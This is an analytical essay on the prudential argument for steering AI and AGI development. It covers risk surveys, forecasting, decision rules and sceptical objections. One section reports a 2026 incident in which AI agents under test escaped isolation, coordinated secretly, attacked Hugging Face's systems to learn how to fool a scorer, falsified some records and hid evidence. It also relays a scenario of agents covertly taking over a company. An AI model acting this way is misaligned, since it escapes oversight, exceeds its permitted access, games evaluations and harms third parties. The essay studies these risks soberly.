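# The Prudential Case for Steering the Development of AI and AGI

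## The argument and the terms it uses

The prudential case for steering artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument from economics and technology policy that societies should deliberately influence which AI systems developers build, how fast they build them and under what safeguards. Its supporters hold that this is needed because a mistake with the most capable systems could be catastrophic and perhaps impossible to undo. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri put the argument briefly in a 2019 paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. They saw a "strong prudential case" for steering all AI development, and above all that of AGI, because they considered its risks existential. They thought a competitive race would make those risks worse.

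The claim takes up two sentences of their paper, after several pages of reasoning. Laid out as premises, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, already does harm that calls for government regulation.
2. AGI would add a risk that narrow AI does not carry, an existential one.
3. That risk has three sources. Developers in a hurry may build a poor-quality system, a malevolent or self-interested group may win the race, or the winner's system may only appear friendly to people.
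4. A competitive race for AGI worsens all three.
5. So societies should steer the development of AI, and should steer AGI harder than the rest.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Naudé and Dimitri pointed to hacking, fake news, biased decisions, invasions of privacy and threats to democracy, along with worries about jobs and inequality.

Premise 4 presupposes that somebody is racing for AGI. In 2019 most of the visible competition was in narrow AI, but the two economists wrote that, given the size of the reward for inventing an AGI, it is precautionary to assume that a race for it is already under way within the general AI race. The argument therefore relies on caution in its premises as well as in its conclusion.

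The conclusion also requires that steering would lower the risk and be worth its cost, but none of the premises establishes either claim. Naudé and Dimitri followed earlier writers in holding that a cost–benefit analysis is impossible because nobody can quantify the risks. They addressed effectiveness with a model of an all-pay contest, in which every team spends resources to compete but only the winner gets the prize, and drew from it proposals such as taxes and public procurement. They dismissed an outright ban on work towards AGI as infeasible.

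### Narrow AI, AGI and existential risk

A narrow AI's ability does not carry over to other work. A program that plays chess well, for example, cannot use that skill to recommend a product. The economist Kaushik Basu (2026) describes AGI as systems that can perform any human cognitive task. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work.

Naudé and Dimitri's column for general readers, *'Artificial general intelligence', economic development and public policy*, called AGI a "far-off dream" and described it as a real superintelligence, without separating the two. This matters for premise 2 because much of the danger in their account depends on the idea that whoever builds the first AGI will hold a world-dominating technology. That is plausible for a superintelligence but much less obvious for a system that does the work of a competent engineer or lawyer,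 although a very large number of cheap copies might have the same effect. Arguments that AGI would lead to superintelligence usually rely on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that has reached human level improves itself or its successors at a growing pace. Someone who doubts the explosion can expect AGI soon and still doubt premise 2.

The premise can also be stated as a matter of degree. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the subject, treats existential risk as more likely to come from future systems with greater capability and generality than from present ones. On this view, danger rises with ability, so the premise doesn't need a threshold between harmless narrow AI and dangerous AGI.

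An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter on AI and global risk, uses an older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which a catastrophe is existential if it permanently extinguishes intelligent life that began on Earth or destroys a part of its potential. Read literally, that definition includes any permanent loss, however small. The requirement that the loss be drastic matters when a self-interested winner keeps the benefits of AGI for a small group. This outcome need not kill anyone, and Naudé and Dimitri themselves called it less dramatic. Under the first definition, it counts as existential only if the group's hold is permanent and everyone else's loss is severe.

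Finally, steering covers any deliberate action by a society to change which AI systems get built, how fast, by whom or under what safeguards. Examples include a tax on unsafe systems and the 2026 proposals to pace the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The argument in premise form is that AGI deserves more steering, but it does not specify how much is enough. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) reason similarly in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They identify features that would make superintelligent AI a distinctive policy problem and derive from them the considerations that long-term policy should weigh more heavily.

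### The three sources of risk and the effect of a race

Two problems underlie the three sources. Naudé and Dimitri took both from Bostrom's 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. The control problem, which many researchers call the alignment problem, is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people and institutions with such AI use it for the common good.

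Naudé and Dimitri use an example from Yudkowsky to show why control is hard. If a developer gives an AGI the goal of preventing all harm to humans, it might follow that instruction exactly, and without malice, by stopping people from crossing the street, since every crossing carries a small chance of injury.

The rushed system and the system that only appears friendly are both failures of control, and both can come from skimping on safety. A team that skips tests to save three months may know it is taking a chance, while a team whose system has passed every test may sincerely but wrongly believe it has succeeded. A malevolent or self-interested winner is a political failure, and solving the control problem does nothing to prevent it. If anything, solving it makes matters worse, because a controllable AI would reliably carry out a dictator's intentions too.

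Yudkowsky identifies a gap in the two definitions. He distinguishes technical failure, where the AI does not work as its builders think it does, from philosophical failure, where the builders succeed at making the wrong thing. Designers who mean well but pursue a mistaken idea of what is good for people would have solved the control problem as Bostrom defines it, but could still leave people much worse off.

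Premise 4 is that a race worsens all three sources. The reasoning is strong for control. Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that a safety mechanism needs six more months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a two-year lead has time for that work, but one with a two-week lead does not, unless it is willing to let a less careful developer finish first. The same applies to safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead of its rivals can accept the slowdown, even briefly. And the more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

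A race has mixed effects on the political problem. Close competition makes it less likely that any one developer becomes powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, which Bostrom notes was one of the stated motives for founding OpenAI. But it also gives more actors access to near-frontier AI. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, the more independent actors have it, the more likely it is that one will use it, by accident or on purpose. Bostrom is also sceptical that many rival AIs would restrain one another, since systems with similar designs may share the same flaw.

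Premise 4 therefore needs correcting. A race worsens the risks of a rushed system and of one that only appears friendly. It probably also raises the chance that a malevolent group gets hold of dangerous AI, while lowering the chance that a single self-interested group captures everything. Anyone who fears monopoly more than accidents has some reason to prefer competition.

### The giant cheesecake fallacy

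Naudé and Dimitri borrowed a joke from Yudkowsky to explain the danger of a system that only appears friendly. Someone argues that the size of cheesecake you can bake depends on your intelligence, so a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and therefore the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument leaves out motive, since being able to do something is no reason to expect that a system will do it unless there is also some reason to think it would want to.

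Naudé and Dimitri used the point against optimists. An AGI might be able to cure diseases and end poverty, but that does not guarantee that it will. Yudkowsky applied the point to both pessimists and optimists. His first example of the fallacy is the argument that we should not build AI because a sufficiently powerful one could wipe out humanity. His second is the argument that we should build it because a powerful AI could save millions of lives. Both arguments depend on the unstated assumption that the AI would decide to do what it could do. He finds the same mistake in the common claim that safe AI is impossible because a clever enough system could rewrite any constraint in its own code. It could, but it would need a motive, and he remarks that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder.

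The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, takes Yudkowsky to mean that anyone who predicts strongly utopian or dystopian results from superhuman AI commits the cheesecake fallacy. This reading is too broad. Yudkowsky's examples are fallacious when no argument supports them. A prediction of disaster that comes with an account of how training would give an AI harmful goals does not commit the fallacy, though it may have other faults.

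The fallacy shows that making an AGI friendly takes work, but it is not evidence that an AGI would probably be hostile or indifferent. Premise 2 needs other support to establish more than a bare possibility. Naudé went further in a survey published the same year, where he wrote that an AGI would more likely pursue its own agenda but gave little argument for why this was more likely.

### Two meanings of "prudential"

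In policy discussions, a prudential measure is a cautious one that a government takes before anyone can prove or measure the harm. Naudé and Dimitri evidently meant the word in this sense, because their sentence about a prudential case comes directly after the remark that nobody can quantify the risks of AGI. In moral philosophy, by contrast, a prudential reason appeals to a person's own good rather than to a duty towards others.

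The second meaning matters because much writing on existential risk appeals to future generations. For example, the Australian Treasury (2026) published a lecture in May that takes advanced AI as its first case. The lecture explains that markets and governments are likely to underinvest in preventing extinction, partly because today's decision-makers do not count the effects of their choices on later people, which are called intergenerational externalities. A prudential argument in the philosophers' sense can leave those later people out, because an AI catastrophe would also kill or dispossess people alive now.

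Self-interest can favour speed over caution, however. As Bostrom observes, almost 1% of the human population dies each year. If superintelligence had a substantial chance of cutting the death rate dramatically, people now alive would gain from getting it sooner, because some of them would die during each year of delay. Someone who weighs all future people equally has less reason to hurry and more reason to concentrate on avoiding catastrophe. Whether the interests of the living favour speed depends on how the danger compares with the benefit.

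What is prudent also depends on whose interests are considered. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the head of each main AI company wants to disarm, but that none can do it alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove its chief executive. If he is right, racing can be prudent for each company but imprudent for everyone together, including the companies. The prudential case is therefore strongest when it argues from caution and the shared interests of people now alive, without giving special weight to future generations, and is addressed to those who can act for everyone alive, in practice mostly governments.

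### Doubting AGI while supporting steering

The two economists did not expect AGI soon. In *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake* (March 2019), Naudé surveyed the economics of AI and concluded that neither mass unemployment nor a singularity, the moment when a superintelligence sets off explosive growth, was imminent. He thought deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was unlikely to lead to AGI, and he repeated the philosopher Luciano Floridi's verdict that current AI had zero intelligence, like an abacus.

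One of his reasons was that scientists did not understand human intelligence well enough to replicate it. Deep learning also seemed to be running into diminishing returns, and he cited a 300,000-fold rise between 2012 and 2018 in the computing power developers used for it. He also quoted the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who argued that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. But he also reported a 2017 survey in which experts on average gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

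Yet the same survey warns of AI arms races, and Naudé thought they were already under way, both among states and among the largest technology companies. The belief that AGI is attainable drives such a race. If governments and large companies believe that more computing power will eventually turn narrow AI into AGI, they will compete for it, and the competition will shape the products they release in the meantime. He listed misuse of data, collusion, cybercrime, discrimination, poor working conditions, illegal surveillance and the prospect of autonomous weapons as problems that such a race makes worse. The race can do this harm even if AGI turns out to be unattainable.

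So a person can consistently think AGI is remote and still want governments to steer AI development. A misguided race harms people now, and even a small chance of AGI may justify some precaution if the loss would be very large. Naudé also conceded that he might be grossly underestimating the long run. He cited Amara's law, which says that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term.

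But these grounds do not all support the same amount of steering. If AGI is impossible, the harms of the race still justify competition law, rules on data and limits on surveillance, much as they would in any other industry, but they don't justify treating AGI as a special case. Special treatment is justified only if premise 2 is true, or at least likely enough to take seriously.

### What has changed since 2019

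The judgement that AI was nowhere near AGI looks much less plausible now than when it was made. One convenient measure of AI capability is the "50% time horizon", which researchers at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators estimate how long an expert needs for each task, fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to that time, and find the time at which the chance is one half.

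*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The last estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the updated measure, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

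AI has solved major open problems in mathematics and has begun to speed up its own development. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research, and add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. An earlier, heavily redacted METR study from the same month estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

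The models still fall behind on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, draws on internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research work are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

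On this evidence, the models of late 2026 are neither narrow AI nor AGI in the sense of matching people across nearly all intellectual work. A single model writes software, does mathematics and grades arguments in philosophy, using the deep learning that Naudé expected to reach its limits. Premises 1 and 2 divided AI into narrow AI, which exists and is not an existential danger, and AGI, which would be dangerous but does not exist. Today's systems fall between the two, so a government that waits for agreement that AGI has arrived before it steers harder may wait too long.

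Premise 2 now depends on how likely a catastrophe is and what avoiding one is worth. The case for acting in advance depends on whether people could correct a mistake with AGI afterwards. Premise 4 depends on why rivals skimp on safety and when they would agree to slow down. The conclusion, premise 5, requires policies that governments and companies can carry out without making matters worse.

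## How likely a catastrophe is, and how to decide when the odds are unknown

Every figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe is a judgement, because there is no record of past ones from which to calculate a rate. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) argue that existential risks in general have no precedent, so arguments about them have to be theoretical, and nobody can check guesses about when or how they might happen.

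Their chapter also sets out the standard argument for the risk, which relies mainly on two theses from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, so a very capable AI could have almost any aim. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any intelligent system will adopt certain subgoals, such as gaining resources and staying switched on, because these help with nearly any aim. If people can also build an AI with a decisive advantage over them, they can build one that they cannot control and that threatens their existence. The conclusion is only that this is possible. To estimate how probable it is, researchers have mostly asked people what they think.

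### What AI researchers answer

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked 1,321 of these researchers for the probability of AI progress "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

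The wording of the question affects the estimates considerably. Another 661 researchers answered a version in which the cause was human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. The two medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could bring about the outcome and can't be more likely than all of them together. No individual contradicted himself, since each answered only one version. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a much larger effect from an earlier survey about human extinction from any cause. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When they had to give odds of one in some number, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

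The researchers' median estimate of the chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have "extremely bad" long-run effects was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though the date by which they gave such machines a 50% chance of existing moved 13 years closer, to 2047. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey says another round took place in 2024, with results "coming soon".

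Some critics think the 5% estimate is too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may have leaned alarmist. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry when they could answer in their own words. That finding is compatible with the 5% estimate, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something she expects to see next year.

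Who answers the question matters more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study, asked a Harvard audience almost the same question before the event began and got a mean of 50.5%. These people had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, so they don't represent any wider group. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, which gave a median of 10.0% with little spread. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the models were probably trained on the same published estimates. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

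### Specialists against forecasters

AI researchers know the technology but have no particular record of predicting its effects. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts, mostly on geopolitics, were unusually accurate, though they generally lack the researchers' technical knowledge. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years.

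The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed both superforecasters and AI experts in a 2022 tournament. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. The experts' figure was less certain, with a confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%, because the tournament had far fewer AI experts than its 88 superforecasters. The institute also asked about catastrophe, which its research director explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* was defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts put the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 20% and superforecasters put it at 9%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%.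 The experts' estimates were therefore about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe, six times for extinction from any cause and eight times for extinction caused by AI.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to narrow the gap through long discussion among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for near-term events that would change their minds, but the best one they found would close only about one percentage point of the gap. They agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects over that period, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how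 quickly and how completely things will go wrong.

Selection explains part of the difference. People who fear AI are more likely to become specialists in its risks, and 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The two groups also reason differently. Superforecasters tend to ask how often predictions of this kind have come true, while specialists reason from how the technology works. Neither method has a track record on unprecedented events.

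### How the forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers since June 2025. Its superforecasters now expect AI to have a larger effect than they did at first. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares the answers of people who took part in both the first wave and the eighth, in spring 2026. In the first, the largest group of superforecasters, 38%, thought AI would most likely be the technology of the decade. In the eighth, the largest group, 43%, expected it to be the technology of the century. On one measure, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The institute's report on the eighth wave gives their median date for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks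 as 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the most recent forecasts of catastrophe, from its ninth wave (19 May to 10 June 2026). If AI progress is slow, the median expert sees a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity in a catastrophe by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the chance rises to 10%, with half of that risk falling before 2050. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, but most people would survive such an event, so these are not estimates of extinction. The experts expected smaller disasters but disagreed about whether these would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

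None of these surveys asked the same people the same catastrophe question in both 2025 and 2026, so any change in the odds has to be inferred. If someone accepts the 2% estimate for slow progress and the 10% estimate for rapid progress, then moving ten percentage points of her belief from slow to rapid raises her overall estimate by 0.8 points. On this reasoning, shorter timelines should raise the odds, though a shift of this size doesn't raise them by much.

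These estimates show that informed people, including professional sceptics, do not treat the risk as zero. Nobody will be able to check the estimates for decades, so we can't yet tell whether any of them is right, and averaging them would only hide the disagreement. The prudential case should therefore hold for any probability of catastrophe from roughly 0.1% to 20% by 2100.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

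A month after the ninth wave closed, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

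The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, whereas OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models had gone to extreme lengths to obtain the test's solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

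People had chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity that month. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed off the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet the next day. They got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

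This is evidence for instrumental convergence, which had been supported mostly by theory. The agents had a narrow goal and pursued it by seeking access, allies and ways to hide evidence. They also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. But nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they wanted power over people, and they didn't keep what they had gained. Most of the agents stopped when their runs ended abruptly on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI says that the main model was a research prototype it never intended to release, and that the guardrails on its public products would have caught the behaviour.

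The investigators' evidence is also limited. They had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a much stronger conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that they could then recruit more capable successors and gradually take over the company's work. A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information helped it do so. This is less reassuring than it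 sounds, because the standard argument doesn't require an AI that hates people or craves power for its own sake.

How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on their starting estimate. If the incident was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, then by Bayes' rule someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% should raise it to about 3%, and someone who put it at 20% should raise it to about 43%. The same evidence widens the gap between them in percentage points. The factor of three is only an illustration, but this is one reason a dramatic event may not settle the dispute.

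### The sceptics' case

The philosopher David Thorstad has made perhaps the most careful case against the importance of existential risk. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and hardware runs into physical limits. A system that improves itself may therefore need ever more effort for each further gain. METR's estimate that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic weakens this argument a little, but a doubling is far from an explosion. A better reply is that AI may be dangerous even without an explosion. The agents of July 2026, which no one would call superintelligent, gained much of their reach by cooperating in large numbers.

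In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad grants that the risk of extinction is high but argues that this does not by itself make reducing the risk more valuable. Suppose that every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds exactly f × v, whatever r is. A higher risk means that there is more to prevent today, but also that humanity would probably not last long afterwards, and the two effects cancel. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life. The astronomical values that some writers on existential risk claim depend on assuming a "time of perils", in which the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there.

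This is a serious problem for arguments that rest on future generations, but much less so for the prudential case, which counts only people now alive. If their remaining lives are worth L to them, cutting the risk r by a fraction f is worth about f × r × L. This value grows in proportion to r, so the odds matter again, and the argument doesn't need to assume a time of perils. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad criticises calculations that ignore later risks or assume enormous future populations. The prudential case avoids those mistakes because it leaves out future generations.

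*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes three objections that circulate in newspapers and interviews, restates them as formal arguments, and finds all three inadequate.

Critics object that talk of extinction increases hype, gives technology executives a platform and distracts politicians from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the evidence suggests otherwise. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. Even if talking about the risk did have these effects, the size of the risk would be unchanged.

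The human frailty objection is that AI endangers humanity only when people are reckless, foolish or malicious, so societies should work on those failings and needn't spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this claim is true but empty if "frailty" covers every mistake that could lead to disaster. Once someone specifies which failings matter, working on them may require studying extreme scenarios, which the objection was supposed to make unnecessary.

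Before an AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it control of resources, automate the economy and fail to switch it off. They could prevent the catastrophe at any of these checkpoints. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building a doomsday computer in the first place. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints by persuasion, hacking or copying itself. The earliest checkpoint, deciding not to build it, works only if people recognise the danger and cooperate, but no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

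Their reply on the later checkpoints depends on the definition of superintelligence. Anyone who doubts that such a system is coming, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology*, can accept the definition and still not be persuaded. Both sides can find some support in the July incident, since people detected and expelled the agents, but only after missing several warnings. The objection does not count against steering, because deciding not to build a dangerous system, or not to connect it to a weapon, is a form of steering.

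### Rules for choosing without reliable odds

A government can weigh a policy's costs and benefits without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, although Naudé and Dimitri concluded that such an analysis is impossible because nobody can quantify the risk. The government can calculate how high the probability would have to be to justify the policy. If a policy costs c and removes a fraction f of the risk of losing L, it pays for itself when the probability is above c/(f × L). Officials then need to judge only whether the probability is above that threshold. This is expected value reasoning, in which one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

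Other decision rules do without probabilities or give disaster extra weight. Under maximin, one picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, following John Rawls, argued in 2006 that this is reasonable only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could lead to an unacceptable outcome. The second condition is doubtful for AI, because most people would care about gains such as cures for major diseases.

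The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects broad precautionary principles but defends one for catastrophic harm. He argues that governments should take special measures against a catastrophic worst case even if they can't reliably estimate its probability. They may pay more than the expected loss, as people do when they buy insurance. But they must also count the measures' own costs and dangers and look for cheaper alternatives.

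The table below compares the rules using made-up numbers. Zero stands for life without advanced AI, 100 for its full benefits and −1,000 for a catastrophe. Steering delays some of the benefits and prevents most of the possible catastrophes. For Sunstein's insurance premium, the catastrophe counts three times, which is one simple way to quantify his idea.

| Choice | AI is safe anyway (98.9%) | Danger that safeguards prevent (1%) | Danger that safeguards miss (0.1%) | Expected value | With catastrophe counted triple | Worst case |
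|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full speed | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | **87.9** | 65.9 | −1,000 |
| Steer | 80 | 80 | −1,000 | 78.9 | **76.9** | −1,000 |
| Stop for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Of the three rules, expected value favours full speed, the catastrophe premium favours steering, and maximin favours a permanent stop. But once the chance of a preventable catastrophe passes about 1.8%, expected value favours steering too. That threshold lies well inside the range of the forecasts, so the choice of forecast matters at least as much as the choice of rule.

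### The dismal theorem

While writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman found a case in which expected value fails, and his reasoning is general. Suppose future consumption is C = e^Y, where Y is uncertain growth, and an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to people, which rises as they get poorer. How much they should give up today for one sure unit in the future then depends on the average of e^(−ηY).

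If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, that average is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for this gives the curve fatter tails, in which the probability of terrible outcomes falls only as a power of their size. Since e^(−ηY) grows exponentially as Y falls, it grows faster than the probabilities shrink, and the average becomes infinite. People should then be willing to give up almost everything to secure a little consumption in the worst future.

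Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He set a limit on how bad things could get, and pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on that limit. William Nordhaus objected in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about tails and preferences, and that societies don't pay unlimited sums to avoid tiny risks of ruin.

Setting aside fates worse than death, the floor for the prudential case is fairly easy to place. The living can lose their lives and everything they care about in them, which is an enormous but finite loss. The theorem therefore doesn't justify unlimited spending on AI safety, but it is a reason to distrust any calculation that uses only a central estimate, such as the 5% median, and ignores the tail.

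### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein objects that strong precautionary principles forbid every option, including doing nothing. If a government must avoid any choice that might cause grave harm, it can't permit AGI. But it can't ban AGI either, because a ban might prevent AI medicine from saving lives or leave the technology to a less careful state.

Maximin has the same problem. Suppose the permanent stop in the table had a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, for example because somebody might build the system in secret. Its worst case would then also be −1,000, and maximin could no longer rank the three options, even though stopping would still be by far the least likely to end in catastrophe.

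So the objection works against rules that consider only whether a catastrophe is possible, but not against rules that compare how likely each option makes it. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a consistency requirement that the principle must not recommend a precaution it would also rule out when applied in the same way. Mandatory testing or a tax on unsafe systems can meet this requirement, but a worldwide ban enforced by military strikes probably can't.

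People who die during a delay would never receive the benefits it postpones, and a prudential argument has to include their loss. Supporters of precaution sometimes reply that delay merely postpones benefits while extinction is irreversible, but that is true only for humanity as a whole.

### Pascal's mugging

The other standard objection is that tiny probabilities of vast harm would dominate every decision. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with an astronomical number of happy days. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

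Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough stake outweighs any tiny probability, requires unlimited stakes, but the prudential case counts at most about eight billion lives. At odds of one in a quadrillion, the expected loss is less than a hundred-thousandth of one life, too little to justify a significant sacrifice. Arguments that count trillions of future people are much more vulnerable to this problem.

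In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed one in 10,000 as the point at which a probability is too small to bother with. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable, and one in 10,000 as about the most that the public should bear. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the risk that it happens. A risk of one in a million a year adds up to about one in 13,000 over the 78 years from the 2022 tournament to 2100.

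The estimates are well above that threshold. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 20,000 a year, the AI experts' 3% is about one in 2,600, and the most sceptical group's 0.12% is about one in 65,000. By the regulators' standard, the mugging objection stops applying once the risk reaches roughly 0.01% by 2100. An opponent who wants to use it has to argue that the true risk is at least ten times lower than the most sceptical group's estimate.

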